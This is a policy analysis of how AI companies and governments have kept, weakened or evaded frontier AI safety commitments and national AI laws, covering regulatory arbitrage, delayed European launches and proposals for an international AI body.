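The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and two of its indicators reward companies for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Its experts also decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, so small differences between companies mean little. But the gap between the first three companies and the last three is large. Wang and colleagues, using a different method, also found Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead.

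### Google and the late model card

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, calling the release experimental. Within days, the public could use the model for free. Google published no safety report at the time. About three weeks later it published a short model card, which summarises a model's abilities and testing, and it published a longer one at the end of April.

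In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models, including this one, went through rigorous checks by Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers. It had earlier said that the model card was missing because the release was experimental, and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available.

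The Seoul text partly supports both sides. Companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model, and Google said it had done so. They also promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, and to be open about how they carry out their commitments, but the text sets no deadline for either. The White House commitments call for a report on each significant new public release, also without a deadline. Google can therefore argue that it met the reporting commitments by publishing a report three weeks later.

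Google's argument about the experimental label is weaker. The Seoul text makes no exception for experiments, and a model that the public can use has been deployed in the ordinary sense of the word. Safety reports are meant to let outsiders judge a model's risks while it still matters, and a company could keep putting off reporting by leaving the word "experimental" on a popular product. Google probably went against the intent of the promise, but whether it violated the wording depends on terms that nobody had defined.

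There was also nobody to decide the matter, since the British and South Korean governments had announced the commitments without setting up a complaints procedure. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that companies pay an outside reviewer to check whether they follow their own frameworks. Anthropic and G42 had already promised such reviews. Anthropic's would cover only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures had made its models safe.

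### Did companies choose the softest promise?

The record of signatures is nearly the reverse of what would be expected if companies had shopped for leniency by signing only the weaker texts. Google, Amazon and IBM accepted the EU code, which is backed by a regulator, but did not sign the Paris Call, which isn't. Meta signed neither. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI signed everything, so they didn't use one promise to avoid another.

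Signing a further text also adds few obligations if it mostly repeats earlier ones. The Seoul commitments restate nearly the whole White House list as "current best practices", and the Paris Call builds on the Seoul commitments. A company that had signed one text had few reasons to refuse the next unless it disliked a new clause.

Companies had much more freedom within the Seoul commitments than in choosing among the five texts. Each company wrote its own thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 frameworks scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to tell whether a risk fit the description. This resembles the ethics shopping that Floridi described, except that companies could write a convenient text themselves instead of looking for one.

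### Promises that nobody enforces

Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the design of the White House commitments, which included no way to monitor what companies did. The Seoul text doesn't include one either, and the OECD only publishes what companies send it. Under all three, a company that breaks its promise risks little more than bad publicity, though American consumer law could in principle treat a broken public promise as deception.

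If lack of enforcement is the main problem, companies should do best on promises that are easy to keep or good for business, and worst on those that are burdensome and hard for outsiders to observe. The White House results mostly fit this pattern. All 16 companies told customers what their models could do, but only two shared non-public information with the government. The results on rewards for people who report flaws fit less well. Companies have good reason to advertise these rewards, since publicity brings in more reports, yet half of the companies scored zero on this promise.

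A lack of enforcement can't explain why OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%, since neither faced a penalty. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The members have more at stake because they build the most capable models and get the most attention from journalists and governments, which may act as a weak form of enforcement. They may also care more about safety or have more staff to write reports.

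Comparing a voluntary text with a binding one would help settle this. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the EU and the United States approached. California, for instance, can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. This is some evidence that the prospect of enforcement gets companies to put their commitments in writing. But the new frameworks still lacked measurable thresholds and independent audits in places, and a company that faces a fine for breaking its promises has a reason to make them vaguer.

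Several people told Transformer for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that the voluntary commitments were a good first step, because they were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see how possible rules worked. The California law and the EU code both rely on safety frameworks, which companies had tried first. If the commitments are seen as a first step, a missed promise is a smaller failure when it leads to a law that works.

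### What competition did to the promises

A company that pauses to make a model safer may lose customers, staff and investors to a rival that doesn't. Competition could therefore lead a company to weaken a promise it made sincerely. Most of the evidence for this comes from companies' revisions to their safety policies in 2025 and 2026.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first check that any such change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would announce the change publicly.

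xAI rewrote its policy between February and August 2025. The February text, which xAI had labelled a draft, promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. In the August version, as Stelling and colleagues report, xAI promised only that it "may" give such experts, or government agencies, unredacted copies of its publications. A promise to notify the police immediately in some situations became a statement that it may notify them. xAI gave no clear justification, so competition is only one possible cause. Lawyers often replace "would" with "may" when a draft becomes official.

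Anthropic's revision is better evidence because the company had the highest-scoring framework and named competition as a reason for giving up the strictest part. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, dropped its promise to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. Anthropic explained the change at length, and Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Time magazine that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

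By July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some cited what competitors might do. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted the institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement.

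Stelling and colleagues warn that standards can also slip when companies measure risk relative to their competitors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies rate their models' danger from 0 to 100, and each promises never to release a model more than 5 points riskier than the riskiest one already available. If that model is rated 20, the first company can release one at 25 and the second can follow with one at 30. After six such releases the highest rating is 50, and neither company has broken its promise. A fixed limit of 30 would have stopped the increase after the second release.

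Some revisions strengthened policies. Google DeepMind expanded its policy to cover the risks of manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) and the use of models inside the company. Meta described its risks in more detail and rose from sixth to fourth place in the index. Companies seem to be analysing risks more thoroughly while promising less about what they would do if the risks proved too high. Competition could explain this, because analysis costs a company far less than a pause.

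The Seoul text makes it hard to say whether dropping the pause broke a promise. Signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its severe risks below their thresholds, whatever their rivals do. But the text also allows their approach to evolve if they give public reasons, as Anthropic did. xAI gave none for its changes, so it has a weaker case that it kept its promise.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they would support the option of a slowdown or pause, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would too. The Future of Life Institute points out that their conditions are strict. Well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would all have to stop at the same time under the same verifiable terms. The companies have not defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to end it. Their offers are consistent with a fear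 of losing ground by stopping alone, but also with a wish to look willing without having to stop.

Competition explains the retreat of the leading companies better than the failures elsewhere. Eight signatories had not published a framework months after the deadline, though writing one takes little work and is unlikely to give a rival much advantage. Lack of enforcement is a better explanation for those cases. The choice between five texts explains very little of either the retreat or the missing frameworks.

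### Do the five texts conflict?

| Text | Models covered | When a company has to stop | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | From September 2023, models more powerful than the company's own best | No rule | Nobody |
| G7 code | Advanced AI systems in general | No set threshold | Nobody, though the OECD publishes companies' answers |
| Seoul | Models that match or exceed the most advanced ones | When it can't keep severe risks below its own thresholds | No appointed body |
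| EU code, safety chapter | Models with "systemic risk" under the AI Act | When it finds the risks unacceptable by its own criteria | The EU's AI Office |
| Paris Call | Frontier models, without a definition | No set threshold, but it must be able to shut its models down | National authorities under their own standards, and outside evaluators "where appropriate" |

A company can comply with all five by taking the widest definition of a covered model, the strictest rule on stopping and the fullest duty to disclose. They come closest to conflicting over publishing test results and keeping dangerous details secret, but the Seoul text exempts information that would increase risk, and the Paris Call limits its request to findings that aren't sensitive.

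Companies have to describe similar work in a public framework, a report to the AI Office and answers to the OECD. The signatories of the Paris Call also want evaluation results in a standard format, which could reduce this repetition if regulators accept the format, or add a fourth document if they don't.

A more serious difference could come from the Seoul text itself. Under it, thresholds should take account of advice from a company's home government, where appropriate, and match the international agreements that government has joined. An American and a Chinese company could therefore set different limits for the same danger and both keep their promises, but people everywhere would be exposed to the model with the looser limit.

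### Risks that none of the promises cover

Companies' own frameworks concentrate on a few dangers, which *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and autonomous behaviour by the models. The EU code adds harmful manipulation and requires companies to look for other severe risks. Of the 12 company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, nine got zero for finding previously unknown risks, and the other three got at most 10%.

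Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computer and strip out its safeguards, which is known as abliteration. The White House and Seoul promises on security cover only weights that a company hasn't released. In the Paris Call, developers acknowledge the danger of abliteration but don't promise any particular action, and their promise to be able to shut models down covers only those they still control. A company can therefore keep all these promises and still have no way to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

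Each text also deals with one company's models at a time. If ten companies release models that each carry a small risk, all ten may stay within their thresholds while the combined risk becomes large. None of the five texts sets a limit for the whole industry or assigns anyone to add up the risks.

Military use is probably the clearest gap. None of the promises limits what armed forces may do with a frontier model, and the AI Act, which underlies the EU code, exempts military systems. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their own bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions and lost a contract over it. But when journalists asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in an American strike on Iran that reportedly killed around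 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system.

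## National AI laws: do companies move to lenient countries?

A company can avoid a voluntary safety promise by not signing it. To avoid a law, it has to move or restructure, keep its product out of the country, or break the law and hope it isn't enforced. The lending studies found that banks change where they operate in response to national rules. AI companies seem mostly to have stayed where they were and kept some products out of strict countries.

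### Arbitrage or fragmentation

In a 2025 article on arbitrage between AI laws, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat regulation as a game with several moves. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade. If they evade, the government tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad that affects people at home. Companies that find the added enforcement too costly can leave the market.

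Governments therefore face a trade-off. If they tolerate evasion, they avoid quarrels with companies and other governments, but their citizens lose protection. Closing every loophole protects their rules but forces companies to build a separate product for that market or abandon it. Lancieri and colleagues call this second danger fragmentation, by which they mean the splitting of national markets, not a patchwork of international bodies. Companies face a similar trade-off, and may come to prefer common rules once they can no longer escape the strict ones.

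In their journal article, Lancieri and colleagues draw their historical examples from competition policy, privacy, intellectual property and cloud computing. In their main example of evasion, which comes from privacy law, they argue that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so prevented it from enforcing the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

In merger control, by contrast, governments used the OECD and the International Competition Network to bring their reviews closer together, because one country's veto can stop a large international merger, which is expensive for everyone involved. That cooperation has weakened as more governments use merger control to protect their own industries.

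Google and Meta are cited as examples of companies that withdrew from China because of its censorship laws. The description fits Google, which moved its search engine out of mainland China in 2010, better than Meta, because the Chinese authorities blocked Facebook in 2009.

### When moving pays

Whether a company gains by moving depends on what triggers the law. Suppose a company earns €100 million a year from customers in its home country and €150 million elsewhere. Complying with a strict new AI law at home would cost €30 million a year, and moving its developers abroad would cost the equivalent of €12 million a year. The table shows the company's yearly profit in millions of euros.

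| Choice | The law covers models built in the country | The law covers models sold in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and comply | 220 | 220 |
| Move, but keep selling there | 238 | 208 |
| Stay, but stop selling there | 120 | 150 |
| Move and stop selling there | 138 | 138 |

If the law covers models built in the country, a company saves money by moving whenever the move costs less than complying. A company that moves must still comply with a law that covers models sold there, so moving only adds €12 million to its costs. It can avoid complying by giving up its home customers, but that makes sense only if they bring in less than the €30 million it would save.

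The same comparison applies to single products. If a feature would earn €20 million in the country but cost €30 million to make compliant, the company will withhold it there and keep selling everything else. Delaying a launch can also be more profitable. If a product would earn €40 million spread evenly over the year, and the regulator will publish guidance after six months that cuts the cost of compliance from €30 million to €5 million, launching now would leave €10 million after compliance costs, and waiting for the guidance would leave €15 million.

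A law on sales also has to be enforced. Suppose the fine for breaking it is €100 million and complying costs €30 million. If a company sees a 20% chance of having to pay the fine, the expected fine is €20 million, and breaking the law is cheaper. At a 40% chance, complying is cheaper. A company with no staff or property in the country is the least likely to have to pay. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet, including those of Europeans. When the Dutch privacy authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024, Clearview said that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the fine could not be enforced.

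The EU's AI Act mainly regulates sales. BISI's *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation* points out that the Act binds organisations that serve EU customers, wherever they are based. It also covers some systems used abroad if people in the EU use the results. A company that moved from Berlin to Boston because of the Act would still have to obey it when serving German customers.

### Which companies have moved

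Uber moved its AI testing because of a rule, though only between American states. In December 2016 it started carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without California's testing permit. When the state cancelled the registration of the 16 cars, Uber trucked them to Arizona, which required no such permit. The move fits the first column of the table because the rule depended on where the cars were tested and the cars were easy to transport. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's tests.

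Nobody seems to have counted how many AI developers have moved their whole company to another country because of a law. United Nations University's article *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, by its rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might take their work to countries with fewer rules, but it gives no example of this happening.

In 2022 the German organisation appliedAI and its partners surveyed 113 European AI start-ups about the planned AI Act, and 16% said they were considering either leaving the EU or giving up AI development, which are very different plans. The start-ups answered before the Act's text was final, when a pessimistic answer might have helped persuade lawmakers to soften it. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply. Within days he said it had no plans to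 leave, and OpenAI has since opened several offices there.

Investment is an indirect sign of where companies want to be. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), an essay against deregulation, argues that money flows towards regulated markets and cites 80% growth in European AI investment. But AI investment was also booming in the United States, where private investors put in about $109 billion in 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index. The European growth shows that the AI Act didn't scare investors away, but not that it attracted them.

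Even a list of companies that had left Europe would not by itself show that regulation drove them out. European start-ups also move to the United States for capital, customers and computing power, and founders who move for those reasons may still mention regulation when journalists ask why they left.

### Products that reach Europe late or never

Launch dates are easier to check than companies' reasons for moving. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, as did 7% in Britain. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share, about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain.

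GovAI found 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or missing support for a language. These judgements rest on public sources, including companies' own explanations, and a company that isn't ready to launch has an incentive to blame regulation. Still, Meta and the other companies gave up customers in these cases, which they are unlikely to have done just to protest against regulation.

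Data protection law was the most common legal obstacle, especially its rules on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any delay, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the AI Office could not yet enforce them. The EU and Britain have nearly the same data protection law, so the text alone can't explain why the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain what it meant for language models.

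The delays also became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model arrived late in the EU or Britain. Europeans had to wait for the highest-ranked model only once, when Anthropic took 71 days to offer Claude 3 Opus in its web app there. Even then, European developers could use the model in their own software from the first day. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, concludes from the GovAI figures that EU rules are stalling AI adoption. That goes further than the data, which cover when models became available, not how many people or businesses used them.

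A company can withhold a feature from a market while still selling the product there. In June 2026 Apple announced that its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms open up to rivals, and said that regulators had rejected all its proposals, including an 18-month plan for introducing the assistant. Europeans still get Siri AI on Macs and watches, where these duties don't apply. Apple therefore withheld only the versions that would have triggered the law, much like the €20 million feature in the example. It may also hope that disappointed customers will put pressure on the EU.

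Customers sometimes get around these decisions. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 without the EU and Britain, and Fortune (2025) described guides that soon appeared for Europeans who wanted to reach it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Until OpenAI brought Sora to both markets about three months after the launch, Europeans who used a VPN had a product that nobody had adapted to European law.

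### Licences that exclude Europeans

A company that publishes a model's weights can restrict who has permission to use them, even though it can't control where people download them. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, people who live in the EU and companies with their main place of business there get no rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. People in the EU may still use finished products that contain these models.

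Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says that a company based outside the EU may build a product on these models and sell it to Europeans, and may even have developers in an EU office do the work. A French start-up therefore can't build on Llama 4, but an American competitor can do so with engineers in Paris and sell the result in France. If the start-up sets up an American subsidiary, the subsidiary may work with the models, but only without the French parent's involvement.

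Meta's licence gives a European start-up a reason to move its head office, even without a change in the law. Moving would give the start-up access to the licensed model, but the AI Act would still apply to it because of its French customers.

The Chinese technology company Tencent goes further by excluding the EU, Britain and South Korea from the licence for its image generator, Hunyuan Image 3.0 (Tencent, 2025). Users may not run the model or use its pictures there. Tencent doesn't explain why in the licence. Strict AI laws can't be the whole explanation, because Britain has no general AI law, but all three places have demanding data protection laws. The weights are still available online, so the clause probably does more to protect Tencent from lawsuits than to stop people in those places from using the model.

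### Choosing a country inside the EU

Companies that stay in the EU may still be able to choose their regulator. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country of a company's main European office leads the cases against it. Many American technology companies have that office in Ireland, and Meta licenses Llama to European users through its Irish company.

Low taxes attracted these companies to Ireland before the GDPR existed, so they didn't all choose the country for its regulator. They may still have benefited from a lenient regulator once there, as Lancieri and colleagues argue. In 2023 the Irish authority wanted to order Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, but it didn't want to fine the company. Other countries' authorities objected, and their joint board made the Irish authority fine Meta €1.2 billion.

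The Irish authority has been less accommodating on AI than this history suggests. In 2024 Meta sent more than two billion notifications telling Europeans that it would train its AI on their public posts unless they objected. CEPA reports that Meta had to pause the plan after the Irish authority said it violated the GDPR. Meta went ahead in May 2025, with changes the authority had asked for. Choosing Ireland delayed Meta by about a year in this case, though a stricter regulator might have delayed it longer.

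The AI Act leaves companies less room to choose their regulator. The AI Office in Brussels supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU. For most other systems, each country's authorities can act against what companies sell there, so a company based in a lenient country still has to deal with stricter authorities in other countries where it sells.

### Training a model abroad

Copyright law works differently, because it usually depends on where someone makes the copy. In 2023 the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, for training the model on millions of Getty's photographs. British law lets people copy works for computer analysis without permission only if the research is non-commercial. But that law applies only to copying in Britain, and Stability had trained the model on rented computers in the United States.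 Getty dropped this part of its claim during the trial in June 2025, because it had no evidence that any training took place in Britain.

Getty then relied on a rule against importing infringing copies, and argued that Stable Diffusion itself was one. The High Court rejected this in November 2025. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could count as an infringing copy, but found that Stable Diffusion neither stores nor reproduces the photographs. Getty won only a small part of its case, on early versions that had generated pictures with its watermark. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal the ruling on imported copies.

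This was a law on building, in the earlier table's terms, and moving cost Stability almost nothing because only the computing had to happen elsewhere. Its office and staff could stay in London. Nobody has shown that Stability chose American computers to avoid British copyright law, and it had an ordinary reason to rent them, since most large data centres were in the United States. American law isn't clearly more lenient either. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a US case over pirated books.

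The EU has tried to make its copyright rule depend on where a model is offered rather than where it is trained. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for European languages, explains that the model relied on the exceptions for text and data mining in the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive. One exception allows companies to copy works for this purpose unless the owner has objected. The AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for respecting such objections, and its preamble says this applies wherever the training took place. The preamble isn't binding, so a court may still have to decide how far the duty reaches.

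Courts may also disagree about whether a model contains copies. A week after the judgment in London, a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's models did contain memorised song lyrics. If that view prevails, a company that trains abroad could still infringe copyright by bringing the finished model to Germany.

### Did the EU weaken its rules to compete?

Governments may loosen their laws because they fear that companies will leave, even if few do. The AI Act is the clearest case to examine. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that it expected to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. Negotiators agreed on the AI part on 7 May 2026, and it became law that summer.

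| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the change |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems sold on their own, such as recruitment software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| The AI Office's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |

The newsletter AI Central attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards, and eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, also cites missing infrastructure.

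Competition played a part as well. The talks nearly collapsed over how to treat AI in industrial products, which is important to German manufacturers. The Korean article *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) gives an estimate of €29,300 a year to keep each high-risk system compliant, and argues that this still burdens European companies trying to catch up with American ones. A company with ten such systems would pay about €293,000 a year. That could hurt a small business, but moving abroad would save the money only if the business also gave up its European customers.

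The EU's rules on general-purpose AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026), and the AI Act's transparency rules took effect the same month (Buza and Vaithyanathan, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, 2026). If the EU had mainly wanted to please the largest AI developers, it would probably have postponed the rules on general-purpose models, which affect them most. Instead, it delayed one part of the law and kept to its schedule on others, which looks more like a delay than a race to the bottom.

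In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a related proposal, the AI Liability Directive, as *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) notes. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to win damages. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement among governments and the European Parliament, but the withdrawal also fitted its new interest in lighter rules.

### Washington, the states and the controls of June 2026

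The United States offers better evidence of deregulation for the sake of competition, because its government openly stated that motive. In January 2025 President Trump issued an order cancelling several of the previous administration's AI safety measures, citing the goal of American leadership in AI. Lancieri and colleagues suggest that companies could take this as an invitation to move their operations there. But most of the leading developers outside China were already American, so the order mainly rewarded companies for staying.

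Abiri calls the reasoning behind such decisions the "Regulation Sacrifice". Governments accept less safety now in the hope of a lasting lead over their rivals, and plan to deal with the dangers later. He objects that the lead doesn't last, and cites figures in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If every country reasons this way, they all end up with weaker rules and none gets far ahead. This race to the bottom can happen without any company moving, because each government reacts to what it thinks the others are doing.

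Congress has been less willing than the president to block state AI laws. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Later that year Congress also dropped a similar ban from the annual defence bill, according to SpeakUp, a company that sells software for reporting misconduct. Then, in December, the president issued an executive order that aims for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and less divergence between states, according to Morgan Lewis' *The New Rules of AI* (2025). The order tells federal lawyers to challenge state laws in court and threatens to withhold some broadband funding from states that keep laws the administration objects to. It can't invalidate those laws itself, which would take Congress or the courts.

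In 2025, Colorado postponed its law on high-risk AI before it took effect, while California passed a safety law for frontier AI in September and New York followed in December. California would have had the most to lose if strict rules drove companies away, because most of the leading American developers are based there.

The federal government then became much stricter about certain models. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, until July. An executive order that month asked developers to let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release. This is officially voluntary, but OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system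 in practice. GovAI thinks American security concerns may now do more than regulation to keep frontier AI from Europeans.

Like the law on building in the earlier table, export controls apply to a product made in the United States wherever its maker sells it. In principle, that gives an American developer a reason to leave, but it would have trouble taking its technology along because sending a controlled model abroad is itself an export.

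Other governments have also been asking for more regulation. In September 2026 more than 30 countries, most of them European, signed a call for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and incident reporting, led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister (Komaitis, 2026, *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*). The call is not binding, but governments in a race to the bottom would be unlikely to sign it. AFP's *US, China, EU* (2026) also describes growing calls around the world to rein in the most powerful systems, even though the three powers regulate AI in different ways.

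### How much the rules differ

Regulatory arbitrage is possible only where laws differ, and national AI laws do differ. The research group Digital Policy Alert compared eleven AI rulebooks in 2024 and found that governments imposed different requirements to implement the same OECD principle. The requirements came from ten policy areas, including consumer protection, data governance and content moderation. More than half concerned either compliance and transparency or the design and testing of systems. *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2026) also found significant differences in the uses and requirements that AI laws cover in the EU, Britain, China, Brazil, Russia and the United States.

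CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared American state laws, the EU code and voluntary commitments, and found that they largely agree on the main duties of frontier AI developers. Developers have to assess dangerous capabilities, take steps to prevent catastrophes and tell the public how they do it. CFR's *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* calls the rules that dozens of countries are building "incompatible", which is too strong for frontier AI in the West.

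CSIS found that the laws differ more in which models and companies they cover, and in details such as deadlines. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while the deadlines in California and the EU depend on how serious the incident is. These differences create extra paperwork, but a company gains little from moving between places with such similar main requirements.

Rules on what a model may tell people are harder to reconcile. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", while a 2025 American order calls for the models that federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral. A model trained to repeat Beijing's political positions would probably fail the American test, so a company that wanted to serve both the Chinese public and American agencies would need two versions. Lancieri and colleagues expect markets to split like this more often, at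 least in fields that governments consider important for security, such as training data and computing power.

### Is there still a Brussels effect?

Instead of making two versions of a product, companies sometimes make only the one that meets the stricter rules. Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who named this the Brussels effect, listed five conditions for it. The market has to be large, and its government has to be both able to enforce strict rules and willing to adopt them. The rules have to apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, and producers must find it hard or expensive to treat markets differently. All five conditions held when the EU required USB-C sockets on phones. Apple put them on iPhones everywhere, because a separate European model would have cost more than it was worth.

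For AI, only the last condition is in doubt. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a company won't want a separate one for Europe. If it filters its training data or tests for dangerous capabilities to satisfy the EU, users in Brazil get the same model. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected parts of the EU's rules to spread. But a company can easily switch off a feature in one country, as the launches of Sora and Siri AI show. It can also file its reports with the AI Office without showing them to anyone else.

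According to Fortune (2025), Hexagon, a Swedish maker of measuring technology, designs most of its products to the strictest rules so that it can sell them everywhere. But it may make exceptions for AI and offer Americans broader features than it could in Europe.

The EU's rules could also spread through other countries' laws. BISI describes South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, as the first comprehensive and binding AI law in the Asia-Pacific region. Like the EU's Act, it sets extra requirements for systems that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. The American state laws also resemble the EU code, but this is weaker evidence of the EU's influence because both build on safety frameworks that companies had already written.

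Lancieri and colleagues thought a Brussels effect in AI unlikely in the short to medium term, because AI matters too much to governments' security and industrial plans. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *AI report card update!* (2026), instead sees a "Washington effect", most visibly in Britain, where a year of promises produced little binding legislation. The firm wrote this in January, when the US government still favoured light regulation. If Britain followed the US example after June, it would have to consider holding back models before their release.

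Large developers did not launch models late in Europe in early 2026, which suggests that they can now tolerate European law but doesn't show that they apply it elsewhere. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only since August. When it first orders a company to change a model, the company will have to decide whether to change it everywhere or only in Europe.

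## Would a single international body have prevented this?

The AI Office can order a company to change a model because EU countries gave it that power over products sold in their territory. No international body has comparable authority over AI. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) found that none played the central role the WTO plays in trade. The lack of such a body counts against the present arrangement only if governments could realistically set up something better.

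### What a central body would need

To stop forum shopping, a central body would need nearly every state as a member and enough authority over AI that decisions made elsewhere carried little weight. Otherwise, a government that disliked its rules could take the issue to another body or start a new one.

Stopping regulatory arbitrage would take binding rules in every country where a company might build or sell its products, and regulators willing to enforce them. National laws could differ as long as they all met a common minimum, strict enough that companies would gain little by moving to a country that required nothing more.

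A body that could only publish recommendations would therefore leave arbitrage untouched, however many members it had.

| Body | Members | Can its rules bind members? | Can one member block a new rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | Nearly every country | Not through recommendations like the one on AI | No |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 128 | Only those that accept a protocol | Yes |
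| EU | 27 | Yes | Not for laws like the AI Act |
| WTO | More than 160 | Yes | Yes, in practice |

The last column presents a dilemma. If every member can block a rule, the government that wants the weakest rule has the most influence. If a majority decides, a government that expects to lose can stay out, and the body loses its near-universal membership. The EU can overrule individual members by majority vote because a member that left would lose free access to its market. Few other international organisations can withhold anything as valuable.

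The number of members a body needs depends on the risk. Roberts and colleagues point out that so few places can develop and regulate advanced AI that an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. That could work for a rule on training frontier models, as long as few other countries can train them. A rule on how the police use facial recognition would need almost every country to join, because any police force can buy the cameras.

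In 2023, three founders of OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for "superintelligence", and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The IAEA sets standards for nuclear activities and inspects them. Roberts and colleagues doubt that this model would work for AI. Inspectors can track nuclear material because it is scarce and physical, but people don't agree on what counts as AI or which harms matter most. An AI agency would also need unprecedented powers, including access to companies' private work. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but gained substantial powers only after governments concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. At that pace, an AI agency founded in 2026 would not gain similar powers until 2037.

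The comparison is somewhat better than they suggest, because advanced AI chips are also physical objects and come from only a few factories. But a data centre full of chips might be training a dangerous model or recommending films, and an inspector can't tell which by counting the chips.

### Trade has a central body, and governments still choose

Trade is a good test of whether a strong central body ends forum shopping. Many countries belong to the WTO and also to regional trade agreements with their own tribunals, so a government with a complaint can file it at the WTO, file it regionally or drop it. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, argues that a government choosing where to file considers both how favourable a ruling it expects and what precedent the ruling would set, because other governments can use the ruling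 later.

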